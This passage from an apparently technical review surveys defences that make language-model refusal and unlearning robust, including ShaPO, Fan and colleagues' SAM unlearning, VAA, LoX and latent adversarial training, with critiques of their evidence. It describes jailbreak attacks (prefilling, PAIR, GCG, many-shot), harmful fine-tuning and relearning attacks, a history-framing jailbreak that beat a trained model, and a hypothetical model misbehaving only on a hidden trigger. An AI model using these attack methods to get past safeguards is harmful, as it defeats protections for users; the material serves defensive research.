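Yang and colleagues presented a more direct use of SAM at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. Their method, ShaPO (sharpness-aware preference optimization), applies the min-max objective to preference training but lets the adversary change only a small set of weights, S:

min over θ of [ max over ‖δ_S‖ ≤ ρ of L(θ + δ_S) ]

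Training works as follows:

1. The researchers freeze the model and train a linear probe on the residual stream after the last layer. The probe is a vector p that separates safe responses from unsafe ones. It minimises the average of log(1 + exp(−y p·h)), where h is the residual stream vector and y is +1 or −1 according to the response's label.
2. Each neuron they consider adds a multiple of a fixed "value vector" to the residual stream. They score every neuron by how closely its value vector lines up with p, in either direction, and put the top 1% in S.
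3. The adversary computes the gradient for the weights in S and moves them uphill by a distance ρ, as in SAM.
4. The trainer then makes the usual SAM update to all the weights, not only those in S. To save time, it does this at every fifth update and trains normally at the others.

#### Why so few neurons?

To justify the restriction, Yang and colleagues measured how much of the worst-case rise in loss they could reproduce by perturbing only the highest-scoring neurons. Perturbing fewer than 0.5% of neurons reproduced over 80% of the rise, far more than perturbing the same number of randomly chosen neurons. They chose the top 1% because perturbing those neurons reproduced over 90%.

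This is good evidence that a few neurons affect the preference loss much more than the rest, but it is less clear that those neurons have much to do with refusal. When the researchers translated the probes into the tokens they most resemble, they got largely swear words and insults for LLaMA-3.2-3B and mostly unrelated fragments for LLaMA-3-8B. A probe trained on safe and unsafe responses can do well by detecting offensive language rather than a decision to refuse.

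#### Token-level and reward-level losses

The token-level version, ShaPO-T, uses the direct preference optimization (DPO) loss, or a variant of it, as L.

The reward-level version, ShaPO-R, takes its targets from a separate reward model R, which scores how safe an answer is. For a prompt x with preferred answer y⁺ and rejected answer y⁻, it uses

t = σ( β_r [ R(x, y⁺) − R(x, y⁻) ] )

q = σ( s(x, y⁺) − s(x, y⁻) )

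L = −[ t log q + (1 − t) log(1 − q) ]

Here s is the trained model's own score for an answer, such as its log-probability, and q is the resulting probability that y⁺ is better. The loss is lowest when q equals the target t. Yang and colleagues set β_r to 10, so if R scores the preferred answer 0.1 higher, t is 0.73. If R scores it 0.1 lower, t is 0.27 and training favours the answer that the dataset marked as worse, so the reward model can correct for a wrong label.

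#### Results on five benchmarks

Yang and colleagues trained four models of 2.8 to 8 billion parameters, all from 2024 or earlier, on one safety dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF. They tested the models on held-out examples from that dataset and on four other benchmarks. The table gives attack success rates for LLaMA-3-8B, as scored by one of two judges. Dr.DPO is a variant of DPO designed to tolerate unreliable preference data.

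| Benchmark | DPO | Dr.DPO | ShaPO-T | ShaPO-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF (same source as training) | 26.6% | 4.4% | 2.8% | 1.1% |
| Do-Not-Answer | 14.2% | 1.0% | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| HarmBench | 41.0% | 2.0% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| HH-RLHF | 23.1% | 4.6% | 2.9% | 1.9% |
| SaladBench | 31.6% | 3.5% | 2.5% | 1.1% |

The comparison with DPO greatly overstates the benefit of ShaPO's perturbation. In a separate test on PKU-SafeRLHF, ShaPO-R had a rate of 16.3% when built on plain DPO, compared with the 1.1% shown above when built on Dr.DPO. The token-level results must also use a stronger loss than DPO, because selective perturbation with plain DPO gave 27.3% on the same test. Dr.DPO is therefore the fair baseline, and most differences between it and ShaPO are one to three points. The exception is Pythia-2.8B, the oldest model, where the average over the four unfamiliar benchmarks and both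 judges was 23.9% with Dr.DPO and 7.7% with ShaPO-T.

None of these rates measures over-refusal.

#### Wrong labels

To simulate unreliable data, Yang and colleagues swapped the better and worse answers in up to 40% of the training pairs for the two smallest models. Both versions of ShaPO kept a higher win rate (how often a judge prefers the model's answer to a reference answer) than every other method at every level of noise, and ShaPO-R did best. But ShaPO-R used a reward model already trained on PKU-SafeRLHF, which gave it indirect access to correct labels that the other methods lacked. The researchers credit the reward model for this result.

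They measured the effects of the reward model and the perturbation separately for LLaMA-3-8B with correct labels. Adding the reward model to DPO cut the attack success rate on PKU-SafeRLHF from 26.6% to 18.4%, and then adding the perturbation cut it further to 16.3%. About four fifths of the gain therefore came from the reward model. ShaPO-T doesn't use the reward model, so its advantage under label noise, though smaller, is better evidence that the perturbation helps.

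#### Selective or uniform perturbation?

The choice of neurons made surprisingly little difference. With plain DPO on LLaMA-3-8B, the attack success rate, averaged over the four unfamiliar benchmarks and both judges, was 22.8% without perturbation, 22.7% with randomly selected neurons, 21.0% with ordinary SAM on all the weights, and 20.2% with ShaPO's selection. On held-out data from the training source, ordinary SAM did better than ShaPO according to both judges.

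Yang and colleagues argue that perturbing all the weights constrains some that the model needs for unfamiliar requests. That could be true, but a 0.8-point gap between single training runs is weak evidence for it. Their finding about the 0.5% of neurons may explain why the gap is small. SAM moves each weight in proportion to its gradient, so if a few neurons account for most of the worst-case loss, most of ordinary SAM's perturbation already falls on them.

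### How far can the weights move safely?

Yang and colleagues also derive a safe radius, the distance that the weights can move before the model becomes unsafe. They treat the model as safe while its alignment loss stays below a threshold τ. At a minimum, as before, moving the weights a distance d raises the loss by at most about ½λd², where λ is the largest curvature. Setting L + ½λd² equal to τ and solving for d gives

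d = √( 2(τ − L) / λ )

If τ − L is 0.5, cutting the curvature from 4 to 1 doubles the safe radius from 0.5 to 1. Doubling the radius again would require cutting the curvature to 0.25.

The formula depends on several assumptions, the first of which is that the gradient is zero. If the gradient instead has length 1, and the worst direction is both the steepest and the most curved, the same reduction in curvature from 4 to 1 increases the safe radius by only about a third, from 0.31 to 0.41.

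It also assumes that the curvature stays the same out to d. The expansion behind the formula is accurate only close to the trained weights, and it doesn't give the distance at which it stops being accurate. A loss can be flat near the minimum and rise sharply further out. Peng and colleagues saw roughly this when they pushed models out of the "safety basin". There is also no fixed limit on how far fine-tuning can move the weights, since an attacker can keep training.

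Another difficulty is that the derivation uses the largest curvature over all the weights, whereas ShaPO targets curvature only within S, and curvature may be higher elsewhere. The improved radius therefore applies only to changes confined to the neurons in S, but quantisation and ordinary fine-tuning change many others. Finally, because L is an average over a dataset, it can stay under τ even if the model starts complying with particular requests.

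Yang and colleagues measured the curvature for LLaMA-3-8B. The largest value was 25.2 before preference training, 15.0 after DPO, 9.5 after Dr.DPO and 6.2 after ShaPO-T. If τ − L were the same for Dr.DPO and ShaPO-T, the safe radius would be 23% larger with ShaPO-T.

However, these numbers do not show that flatness caused the safer behaviour. DPO and Dr.DPO also flattened the loss, without perturbing anything. One likely reason is the shape of the preference loss, −log σ(m), where m is the margin by which the model favours the better answer. Its curvature with respect to m is σ(m)(1 − σ(m)), which is 0.25 at m = 0 and only 0.018 at m = 4. Any training that increases m therefore tends to flatten the loss, and ShaPO produced the largest margins of the methods compared. To isolate the effect of flatness, the researchers would need to compare models with equal margins.

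More importantly, ShaPO's developers never quantised, added noise to or fine-tuned the finished models to test whether they still refused. The benchmark results are evidence that ShaPO generalises better to unfamiliar harmful requests, but only its formula supports the claim that it protects against changes to the weights.

### Making forgotten knowledge harder to relearn

The best direct test of weight robustness comes from a neighbouring problem. Unlearning trains a model to lose particular knowledge, such as hazardous biology, and a relearning attack fine-tunes the model on a little of that material to bring it back. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, applied SAM to the forgetting part of the objective:

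min over θ of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of L_forget(θ + δ) + κ L_retain(θ) ]

L_forget is low when the model has lost the targeted knowledge. L_retain is the ordinary loss on text the model should still handle well, and κ balances the two. A relearning attack is meant to raise L_forget, so the inner step imitates the start of such an attack.

Fan and colleagues' main unlearning method was negative preference optimization (NPO), a preference loss that treats the material to forget as the rejected answer and has no preferred answer. They compared SAM with four other ways of smoothing the forget loss: averaging over random weight perturbations, penalising the gradient's length, penalising curvature, and averaging the weights from several points in training. The table shows the accuracy of Zephyr-7B-beta, a 2023 model, on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, where lower is better.

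| Unlearning method | Before attack | 20 examples, one pass | 60 examples, one pass | 20 examples, three passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 26% | 43% | 63% | 63% |
| NPO + SAM | 26% | 30% | 55% | 41% |
| NPO + random perturbations | 26% | 35% | 59% | 58% |
| NPO + gradient penalty | 27% | 39% | 57% | 57% |
| NPO + curvature penalty | 25% | 38% | 57% | 48% |
| NPO + weight averaging | 26% | 31% | 60% | 57% |

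SAM gave the best protection in all three attacks, although it tied with random perturbations at 50% after one pass through 40 examples. With 20 examples, its advantage over random perturbations was five points after one pass and 17 points after three, so choosing the worst direction seems to matter when the attacker trains for longer. None of the methods stopped the model from relearning.

SAM also helped when the attacker fine-tuned on unrelated material, including news articles and school math problems. It helped less on a test of forgetting news articles. A measure of word-for-word recall was 58.3 before unlearning, and it climbed back to 56.6 with NPO and to 51.5 with SAM.

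The radius needed tuning. In a similar test with the Harry Potter books, a radius of 0.01 cut word-for-word recall after relearning from 67.5 to 58.4, but a radius of 0.001 gave 70.9, slightly worse than without SAM. At a radius of 0.1, forgetting before the attack was still complete and recall after it was lower still, at 53.0, but the model's score on knowledge it should have kept fell from 35.5 to 23.9. Fan and colleagues say that this radius interferes with forgetting, but their figures suggest that it damages retained knowledge instead.

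#### More perturbed layers gave more protection

Fan and colleagues repeated the experiment with RMU, an unlearning method that changes only three of the model's 32 layers. SAM helped much less there. After relearning from 20 examples, the model's accuracy was 58% with SAM and 61% without it. Perturbing the first seven layers worked better than perturbing the three that RMU edits.

This seems to contradict ShaPO, where results got worse once the perturbation covered more than 1% of neurons, but the two experiments tested different things. Yang and colleagues tested unchanged models on unfamiliar requests. Fan and colleagues let an attacker retrain any layer, so protecting only part of the model would help little.

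#### Resistance to jailbreaks

Fan and colleagues also attacked the unlearned models with optimised adversarial prompts, without changing the weights. NPO lost much of its effect, while NPO with SAM and NPO with random perturbations lost none. The researchers traced this difference to the first few tokens of an answer, where the NPO model still behaved much like the original but the smoothed models already differed from it.

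So training against weight changes can also protect against prompts, as the earlier argument about the first weight matrix suggests. But random perturbations worked as well as SAM here, so this result does not show that the perturbation has to be worst-case.

It is also uncertain how much of this carries over to refusal. Refusal training usually leaves the harmful knowledge in place, so an attacker may have less to undo.

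### Protecting the examples that fail first

Refusal training does not protect all requests equally. In *Vulnerability-Aware Alignment*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a safety-trained model on instruction data containing 10% harmful examples and recorded which of its original safety examples it began to answer harmfully. Mostly the same examples failed across different tasks and different amounts of harmful data. The loss on these examples was more sensitive to changes in the weights.

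Their method, VAA, uses this trial run to sort the safety data into a vulnerable group and an invulnerable one. For each group i, it mixes the ordinary loss with the loss after a SAM step δ_i that targets that group alone:

f_i(θ) = (1 − w) L_i(θ) + w L_i(θ + δ_i)

The weight w rises from 0 to 1 during training, so the model learns to refuse before the adversary reaches full strength. At each step a sampler picks one group to train on, with a probability that grows exponentially with f_i, so the group that is doing worse is picked more often. This is meant to minimise the larger of the two losses instead of the average, which the bigger, easier group would dominate.

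Chen and colleagues then fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on four ordinary tasks with 10% harmful examples mixed in. On average, a moderation model classed 24.8% of the VAA model's answers to harmful requests as harmful, compared with 34.5% after standard safety training. VAA also helped when the fine-tuning data were harmless, cutting the rate of harmful answers from 23.1% to 12.4% after fine-tuning on a sentiment-classification task. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so these results are directly relevant to tampering.

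The results do not show which part of VAA is responsible for the improvement. On the sentiment task with 10% harmful data, the rate was 32.9% with standard training, 26.4% with VAA but no groups, and 20.0% with full VAA. If the version without groups kept the weight perturbation, perturbation and grouping contributed about equally. This split is only a guess, because the main ablations vary the groups and the sampling but never remove the perturbation.

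*Antibody* (2026) flattens the loss on harmful examples instead of the alignment loss, to give a later attacker smaller gradients to follow. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) applies an adaptive form of SAM while a customer fine-tunes on harmless data. This reduced the early collapse of refusal but became less effective at 5,000 examples, and the customer has to agree to use it.

### Flatter, or just further from the edge?

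A model can also become more robust to weight changes without any perturbation in training. Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LoX*, took the change that safety training had made to each weight matrix, ΔW, kept only its few strongest components, and added more of them:

W_new = W_base + ΔW + α P(ΔW)

Here P keeps the strongest components (six in the main experiment), and α was 1.25. This requires no training. After fine-tuning on the harmless Dolly data, the attack success rate of LLaMA-2-7B was 7% with LoX and 52% without it. After fine-tuning on openly harmful examples, the rates were 9% and 63%. But when the original safety training had used about a third as much data, LoX raised the success rate of one attack from 69% to 81%.

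Perin and colleagues say that LoX works by moving the model from a narrow valley into a flatter region. Their evidence is a map of attack success along two directions, one for the extrapolation and one for fine-tuning. But an attack success rate cannot go below zero, so any point well inside the safe region will look flat on such a map. The map fits equally well with a simpler explanation, that LoX moved the model further from the edge of the safe region, so the same fine-tuning no longer pushed it out.

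This could also explain some of the benefit of SAM. In the unlearning tests, accuracy before the attack was already close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so we can't tell from it whether SAM had suppressed the knowledge more deeply than plain NPO. A fair control would continue plain NPO until its forget loss matched the SAM model's, then attack both. VAA needs a control that keeps the groups but removes the perturbation. ShaPO still needs a simpler test, which would count how often finished ShaPO and Dr.DPO models refuse after being quantised and fine-tuned.

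## How does training against activation changes work, and how does it relate to changing weights?

SAM and related methods perturb the weights during training. Latent adversarial training (LAT) instead perturbs the activations, usually separately for each input. LAT grew out of a concern about inputs that no tester could produce.

### From imagined inputs to edited activations

Ordinary adversarial training needs an input that makes the model misbehave. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (Hubinger, 2019) discussed an example from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano in which finding such an input is practically impossible. Suppose a model behaves badly only when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a very large number that nobody was known to have factored. The adversary would have to factor the number to trigger the behaviour in training. The model only has to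 multiply the factors to check them, and it could encounter them after deployment if somebody published them.

Christiano proposed making the adversary's job easier by having it only describe an input, for instance as one that contains the factors, rather than produce it. Hubinger scored each description by multiplying the probability that a real situation fits it by the probability that the model behaves badly in a situation that does. Nobody can run a model on a description, so estimating the second probability requires examining the model's internals. Hubinger concluded that the approach was unlikely to work without much better tools for doing that.

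In *Latent Adversarial Training*, Adam Jermyn (2022) suggested letting the adversary edit the model's activations directly. He called the model in training the Agent and its adversary the Surgeon. The Agent processes an input, the Surgeon searches for a change to the activations that raises the loss, and the trainer updates the Agent while treating that change as fixed. In the RSA-2048 case, if a switch inside the model turns on the bad behaviour, the Surgeon can find and flip it without factoring anything.

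Image researchers had already used the name. The 2019 paper *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models* showed that classifiers trained to withstand altered images were still highly sensitive to small changes in their inner-layer activations. It then fine-tuned the classifiers against such changes.

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) applied the method to language models of up to 7 billion parameters in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*. They pointed out that some internal states cannot arise from any real input, so an adversary that edits activations has more freedom than one that edits inputs. But a model that withstands this adversary may still fail against a new jailbreak. An adversary that can only make edits of limited size only reaches states close to those produced by the training prompts, and the jailbreak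 may produce states far from them.

LAT's early results depended heavily on the task. For image classifiers, the measure combined accuracy on ordinary images with accuracy under 18 kinds of attack absent from training. LAT improved this measure 68% more than adversarial training on the images did. For a text classifier facing adversarial examples written by people, the advantage was 1.1%. One possible reason for the smaller advantage is that the text baseline also perturbed internal values, since it changed the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the bottom of the network.

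### What the adversary aims for

To write the objective down, split the model in two at some layer. A feature extractor f turns the input x into activations, and an output function g turns those activations into an answer. The adversary acts between them, so the model computes g(f(x) + δ). Casper and colleagues used an untargeted objective, in which the adversary raises the loss on good behaviour:

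min over θ of Σᵢ [ max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of L( g(f(xᵢ) + δᵢ), yᵢ ) ]

An untargeted adversary needs only prompts xᵢ and good answers yᵢ. The developer doesn't have to know what a failure would look like, so this approach suits dangers that nobody has foreseen. But the loss on a refusal rises whether the model gives harmful instructions or produces gibberish. The adversary can therefore succeed by making the model incoherent, and the model is then trained to resist a failure that no attacker wants.

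Sheshadri and colleagues gave the adversary a target. It lowers the loss on a specified bad answer ỹᵢ:

δᵢ = the δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε that minimises L( g(f(xᵢ) + δ), ỹᵢ )

Targeted training requires the developer to supply examples of the bad behaviour, but not the jailbreak or trigger that would bring it out. In a comparison of the two methods, untargeted training did about as well as targeted training or slightly worse against most jailbreaks, and much worse against two kinds.

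#### Variants that need no harmful answer

Some later methods do without the harmful answer. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, describe one family that also skips the search. It uses the refusal direction, a direction in activation space along which harmful and harmless requests differ and which helps to cause refusal. The perturbation is a difference between two averages:

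δ = (mean activation on harmless prompts) − (mean activation on harmful prompts)

Adding δ to a harmful prompt's activations moves them towards those of harmless prompts, which can stop the model from refusing. The method requires only two sets of prompts.

Chen and colleagues object that both approaches train against too narrow a range of failures. A fixed target produces much the same kind of harmful answer each time, and removing the refusal direction mostly produces plain compliance, while real jailbreaks also elicit role play, code and answers in other languages. Their adversary searches for several vectors v₁ to v_K at an early layer. It measures the average shift cₖ that each vector causes at a deeper layer across a batch of harmful prompts, and these shifts form the columns of a matrix C. The adversary then maximises the nuclear norm of C, the sum of its singular values, which is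 large when the shifts are long and point in different directions. For example, two shifts of length 1 give a norm of 2 if they are at right angles, but only about 1.41 if they are identical.

That objective does not refer to harm, so in principle the adversary could satisfy it with perturbations that make the model produce nonsense. Chen and colleagues report that the adversary's perturbations remained effective as attacks, which suggests that this mostly did not happen.

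*Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) describes adversarial training that uses no harmful material. The model is trained on 66 statements from personality psychology, on the hypothesis that its representations of personality share structure with its avoidance of harm.

### One training step

For refusal training, Sheshadri and colleagues gave each example three pieces of text: a harmful request x, a refusal c and a harmful answer r. Mistral-7B wrote the requests, Zephyr-7B-beta wrote the harmful answers, and Llama-2-7B-chat, prompted to refuse, wrote the refusals. A training step on the same Llama-2 model, which has 32 layers, goes as follows:

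1. The model reads the request, and the adversary adds a perturbation to the residual stream at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30. Each layer has its own limit ε.
2. The adversary adjusts all four perturbations together to lower L_attack = −log P(r | x, δ) − log(1 − P(c | x, δ)). The first term makes the harmful answer more likely, and the second makes the refusal less likely.
3. After each adjustment, the procedure shrinks any perturbation that has grown longer than ε. If ε is 6 and a step takes the length to 7.5, it multiplies the perturbation by 0.8. This combination of steps and shrinking is projected gradient descent.
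4. The trainer holds the final perturbations fixed and computes the opposite loss, L_defence = −log P(c | x, δ) − log(1 − P(r | x, δ)).
5. The trainer adds a loss on harmless conversations, updates the weights to lower the total, and discards the perturbations.

The term −log(1 − p) trains the model away from a harmful answer, and its effect weakens as the answer becomes less likely. For a single token, the term is 2.30 when the token's probability p is 0.9 and 0.11 when p is 0.1. Maximising the loss on the harmful answer would instead keep pushing the model away however unlikely the answer became, which could damage the model's language in general.

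The adversary perturbs activations only at the prompt's token positions, because the same perturbation has to work with two different answers and the prompt is the part they share. A perturbation fitted to the tokens of one answer would make no sense at the same positions in the other. Perturbing the prompt's activations still affects the whole answer, because attention carries information from the prompt to later positions.

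The loss on harmless conversations keeps the model useful. Sheshadri and colleagues trained Llama-2 on the answers in a general chat dataset, but for Llama-3 they used a KL penalty, which grows as the model's next-token probabilities move away from those of a frozen copy of the original. They found that the KL penalty generally worked better, and suggested it may help most when the dataset's answers are worse than the model's own.

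Both versions apply perturbations only to harmful requests, so the model could learn to refuse whenever its activations are disturbed. That would not help against jailbreaks that disturb the activations differently. Chen and colleagues apply their perturbations to harmless prompts too and penalise the model if its answers change, which should discourage it from learning this shortcut.

*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) follows the same pattern, with a perturbation limit of 6.0 at the embeddings and at layers 8, 16 and 24. In each round, the adversary takes 16 gradient steps, compared with one in SAM, and the trainer makes four weight updates. LAT also avoids the difficulty that Tsai and colleagues noted for weight perturbations, because its adversary changes activations while its trainer changes weights.

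### Why the adversary needs limits

If an adversary's perturbations are unlimited, it can always make the model fail, and the model learns nothing useful from training against it. Jermyn gives the example of a model that must never output the word "kill". Leaving aside a final rescaling, the model scores each token t by taking the dot product of its last activation vector h and the token's weight vector uₜ. Adding a perturbation δ to h in the direction of uₜ raises the score by ‖δ‖‖uₜ‖, regardless of what the earlier layers computed. If δ is large enough, the token for "kill" gets the highest score, and there is no later layer to correct the result.

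Jermyn therefore wanted to keep the Surgeon away from the last few layers, let it change no more than perhaps 10% of the activations in a layer, and cap the size of each change. A trainer could start with tight limits and relax them as the Agent improved. A commenter on his post pointed out a problem with capping each activation separately. If one activation becomes very large when the trigger is present, a capped Surgeon could never set it high enough. It would have to search for many small changes earlier in the network, which might be as hard as finding the trigger itself. The commenter suggested an overall budget for the changes instead.

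Later work limits the L2 norm of the combined change to a layer's activations. With a limit of 6 and 4,096 activations, an adversary can change one activation by 6 or all of them by about 0.09 each.

Sheshadri and colleagues seem to break Jermyn's rule about location by attacking layer 30 of 32, but this is less serious because they perturb only the prompt. The model predicts the first token of its answer at the last position of the prompt, so the adversary can almost completely control that token. From layer 30, the adversary can influence the rest of the answer only through attention in the remaining layers.

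An attack's strength matters as much as its location. When Sheshadri and colleagues added LAT to RMU, an unlearning method that edits three layers, attacking the earliest of the three required a smaller radius than attacking elsewhere. When the radius was too large, the model failed to unlearn at all. Excessive weight perturbations had similarly ruined Tsai and colleagues' digit classifier.

It is hard to say in advance what radius is too large. Casper and colleagues report that they could not interpret the size of a perturbation or find a principled way to choose it. They clipped every perturbed activation to the range found in the current batch, to keep the adversary out of irrelevant regions. They also tried scaling the limit to each neuron's usual variation, but this made no clear difference. Sheshadri and colleagues tested a similar correction on unlearning, because a plain L2 limit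 ignores that activations vary much more in some directions than in others. The correction weakened the unlearning but reduced the damage to general ability.

Another weakness of a fixed ε is that training can reduce a perturbation's effect by making the activations larger. A perturbation of length 2 is 4% of an activation vector of length 50. If training doubles the vector's length, the same perturbation is only 2% of it. A transformer rescales the residual stream before each layer processes it, so the perturbation's effect depends on this percentage. The model would then look more robust without having learned anything about harmful requests.

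### Translating between activations and weights

The ratio of a perturbation's length to the activation's length also links the two kinds of training. *Why Steering Works* (2026) puts both kinds of change into one formula. If a layer multiplies its input h by a weight matrix W and adds a fixed vector b, called the bias, then after a change its output is

(W + ΔW)h + (b + Δb)

A weight change ΔW shifts the output by ΔW·h, which depends on the input h. Adding the same vector to the activations every time has the same effect as changing the bias b. The target-free adversary of Chen and colleagues adds one vector at every token position of every prompt, which is mathematically a bias perturbation. The adversary of Sheshadri and colleagues is less constrained because it can add a different vector at each position of each prompt.

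Suppose an adversary has found a harmful shift δ for one input h. The size of the weight change that would produce the same shift follows from a standard inequality. Multiplying by ΔW can stretch a vector by at most ‖ΔW‖, so ‖δ‖ = ‖ΔW·h‖ ≤ ‖ΔW‖‖h‖, and therefore

‖ΔW‖ ≥ ‖δ‖ / ‖h‖

The matrix ΔW = δhᵀ/‖h‖² achieves this minimum. Applied to h, it gives exactly δ. If δ has length 2 and h has length 50, the smallest weight change that produces δ has norm 2/50 = 0.04.

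This weight change also shifts the layer's output for any other input h′ by δ(h·h′)/‖h‖². The shift is zero if h′ is perpendicular to h, and half of δ if h′ has the same length as h and lies at 60 degrees to it. An attacker who changes the weights to break one refusal will therefore also change the activations on similar prompts.

#### Which kind of robustness is stronger?

Take any weight change in this layer with norm at most ρ. At every token position t of every input, it shifts the output by at most ρ‖hₜ‖. So if the model behaves well under every combination of shifts up to that size, at all positions, it must also behave well under the weight change. In terms of loss:

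max over ‖ΔW‖ ≤ ρ of the average loss ≤ average over inputs of [ max over all shifts with ‖δₜ‖ ≤ ρ‖hₜ‖ of the loss ]

Full robustness to activation shifts in one layer's output therefore guarantees robustness to weight changes in that layer.

The reverse does not hold, because a single weight change cannot produce every combination of activation shifts. For example, two positions in a prompt might have activation vectors that both have length 50 and differ by a vector of length 1. An activation adversary can shift one by +2 in some direction and the other by −2. A weight change that did the same would have to map the length-1 difference between the activations to a length-4 difference between the shifts, so its norm would be at least 4, which is 100 times the 0.04 needed for either shift alone. A model could withstand every weight change of norm 0.04 and still fail against this pair of shifts.

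The two kinds of change become exactly equivalent if one matrix A sets the activation shifts for all inputs. *Towards Robust Out-of-Distribution Generalization Bounds via Sharpness* (2024) describes a property called feature robustness, which limits how much the loss may change when such a matrix perturbs a layer's features φ(x). If the next layer multiplies those features by w, then

w(φ(x) + Aφ(x)) = (w + wA)φ(x)

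so perturbing the features by A is the same as perturbing the weights by wA.

Experiments suggest that small activation changes can achieve much of what fine-tuning does. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) reports that trained activation shifts came within 0.2% to 0.9% of the accuracy of full fine-tuning while training only 0.04% as many parameters. The paper's equivalence between weight updates and activation shifts is a first-order approximation, so it may fail for large changes. Vaccine, a method for resisting harmful fine-tuning, relies on a similar link when it perturbs activations to prepare a model for later weight updates.

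#### Why LAT does not give the guarantee

In practice, LAT falls well short of the condition in the inequality. The condition covers every token position, but Sheshadri and colleagues perturb activations only at the prompt's tokens. A weight change also affects the model as it writes its answer, so it could make a model that began by refusing go on to comply. The condition also sets the limit at each position in proportion to ‖hₜ‖, while LAT uses a fixed ε for each layer. An ε of 6 allows a 12% shift in an activation of length 50 but only a 3% shift in one of length 200.

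The inequality also covers only one layer, and an attacker can alter all of them. LAT perturbs the residual stream at about four points. A weight change in an earlier layer appears as a shift at the next of these points, but the layers in between may have made it larger than ε. LAT doesn't cover weight changes after the last point. The guarantee also requires good behaviour under every permitted shift, while LAT tests only the one its gradient steps find, often aimed at a single harmful answer.

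Experiments therefore have to test whether LAT protects against weight changes. Sheshadri and colleagues did this by unlearning hazardous knowledge from Zephyr-7B-beta, with and without LAT, and then repeatedly fine-tuning the model on two examples of the forgotten material. On average, fine-tuning closed 74.7% of the gap to the original model's score when unlearning was done without LAT, and 59.9% when it was done with LAT. Their results for gradient ascent, an unlearning method that raises the loss on the unwanted text, make the benefit less certain. Accuracy on biology questions rose from 37.4% to 63.0% without LAT and from 26.9% to 55.4% with it. The LAT model ended lower because it started lower, but it regained 28.5 points, compared with 25.6 without LAT. In this case, LAT seems to have made the model forget more thoroughly without slowing relearning.

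## Does latent adversarial training make refusal harder to break?

Latent adversarial training (LAT) made refusal much harder to break with a single prompt on chat models from 2023 and 2024. It protected less consistently against attackers who can edit the model's activations. None of the main studies tested a model larger than 14 billion parameters.

### The original refusal experiments

Sheshadri and colleagues trained two chat models, Llama-2-7B (2023) and Llama-3-8B (2024). Their baseline was refusal training without perturbations. The LAT models had the same refusal training, but with adversarial perturbations to the token embeddings and the residual stream. They ran each method with three random seeds.

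The researchers then tried six attacks. The simplest was to make the harmful request directly. In PAIR, a second language model keeps rewriting the request until the target complies. Prefilling supplies the first words of a compliant answer and lets the model continue. AutoPrompt and GCG use the model's gradients to search for strings of tokens that make compliance more likely. The many-shot attack, which the researchers combined with GCG, fills the prompt with examples of compliance. The table gives attack success rates for Llama-3-8B according to StrongReject, an automated grader.

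| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | With untargeted LAT | With targeted LAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 9.9% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling | 48.8% | 13.5% | 37.5% | 6.8% |
| AutoPrompt | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 7.6% | 0.9% |
| Many-shot with GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Prefilling was by far the strongest attack on the original model. Targeted LAT cut its success rate from 48.8% to 6.8%, compared with 13.5% for refusal training alone. The last two figures come from only three runs each and have standard errors of about two percentage points, so LAT probably helps here, but the size of the gain is uncertain.

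Against prefilling and GCG, untargeted LAT did worse than refusal training with no perturbations at all, so perturbing activations does not automatically help.

The Llama-3 results don't show how much of the effect came from the residual-stream perturbations and how much from the embedding perturbations, because no Llama-3 model was trained with embedding perturbations alone. The Llama-2 experiment included such a model. As measured by the HarmBench classifier, which served as a second grader, adding residual-stream perturbations cut PAIR's success rate from 17.7% to 5.0% and GCG's from 8.0% to 1.8%. Prefilling's success rate went from 14.6% to 12.2%, a difference well within the error. Some of the Llama-3 model's resistance to prefilling may therefore come from the embedding perturbations.

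On Llama-2, the researchers also compared LAT with R2D2, which trains the model on strings found by GCG and takes far more compute. Against the R2D2 model, PAIR succeeded 18.0% of the time, prefilling 21.5% and GCG 2.8%. LAT did at least as well against GCG without training on any GCG strings, which is good evidence that training on perturbed activations can protect a model against some attacks it never saw in training.

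The absolute success rates are much less reliable than the ranking of the methods. PAIR succeeded against the original Llama-3 8.9% of the time according to StrongReject and 54.0% according to the HarmBench classifier. Sheshadri and colleagues checked answers by hand and estimated that in some cases most of the successes StrongReject counted may have been false positives.

They also tried to break the LAT version of Llama-3 themselves. This was relatively difficult, but they succeeded by presenting a request about making a weapon as curiosity about history. That approach needs no gradients or automated search, so an ordinary user could find it by accident.

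### Relearning after unlearning

The relearning experiments described earlier measured recovery as a share of the gap to the original model's score, so the same gain in points counts as less recovery for a model that scored lower after unlearning. On cybersecurity questions, accuracy after unlearning with the RMU method was 28.4% without LAT and 24.4% with it. After relearning, the two models reached 35.0% and 31.0%. Both regained 6.6 points, but that was 45% of the gap for the model without LAT and 35% for the model with it.

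After relearning, the RMU model scored 50.3% on biology questions without LAT and 43.0% with it. The standard errors were 5.8 and 7.4 points, so this difference could easily be due to chance.

LAT helped more clearly when the attacker used prompts instead of further training. Sheshadri and colleagues made Llama-2 unlearn the Harry Potter books, then scored from 0 to 1 how much its continuations revealed about them. With a summary of the series in the prompt, the original model scored 0.575, the unlearned model 0.116, and the unlearned model with LAT 0.039. LAT also lowered the score for prompts in Spanish from 0.038 to 0.012.

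### What happens to the refusal direction

A model may refuse more often because its refusal mechanism is harder to break, or because the same mechanism has a lower threshold. Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) examined the internals of three versions of Llama-2-7B in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*: the original chat model, one trained with embedding perturbations, and one trained with untargeted LAT at the fourth layer.

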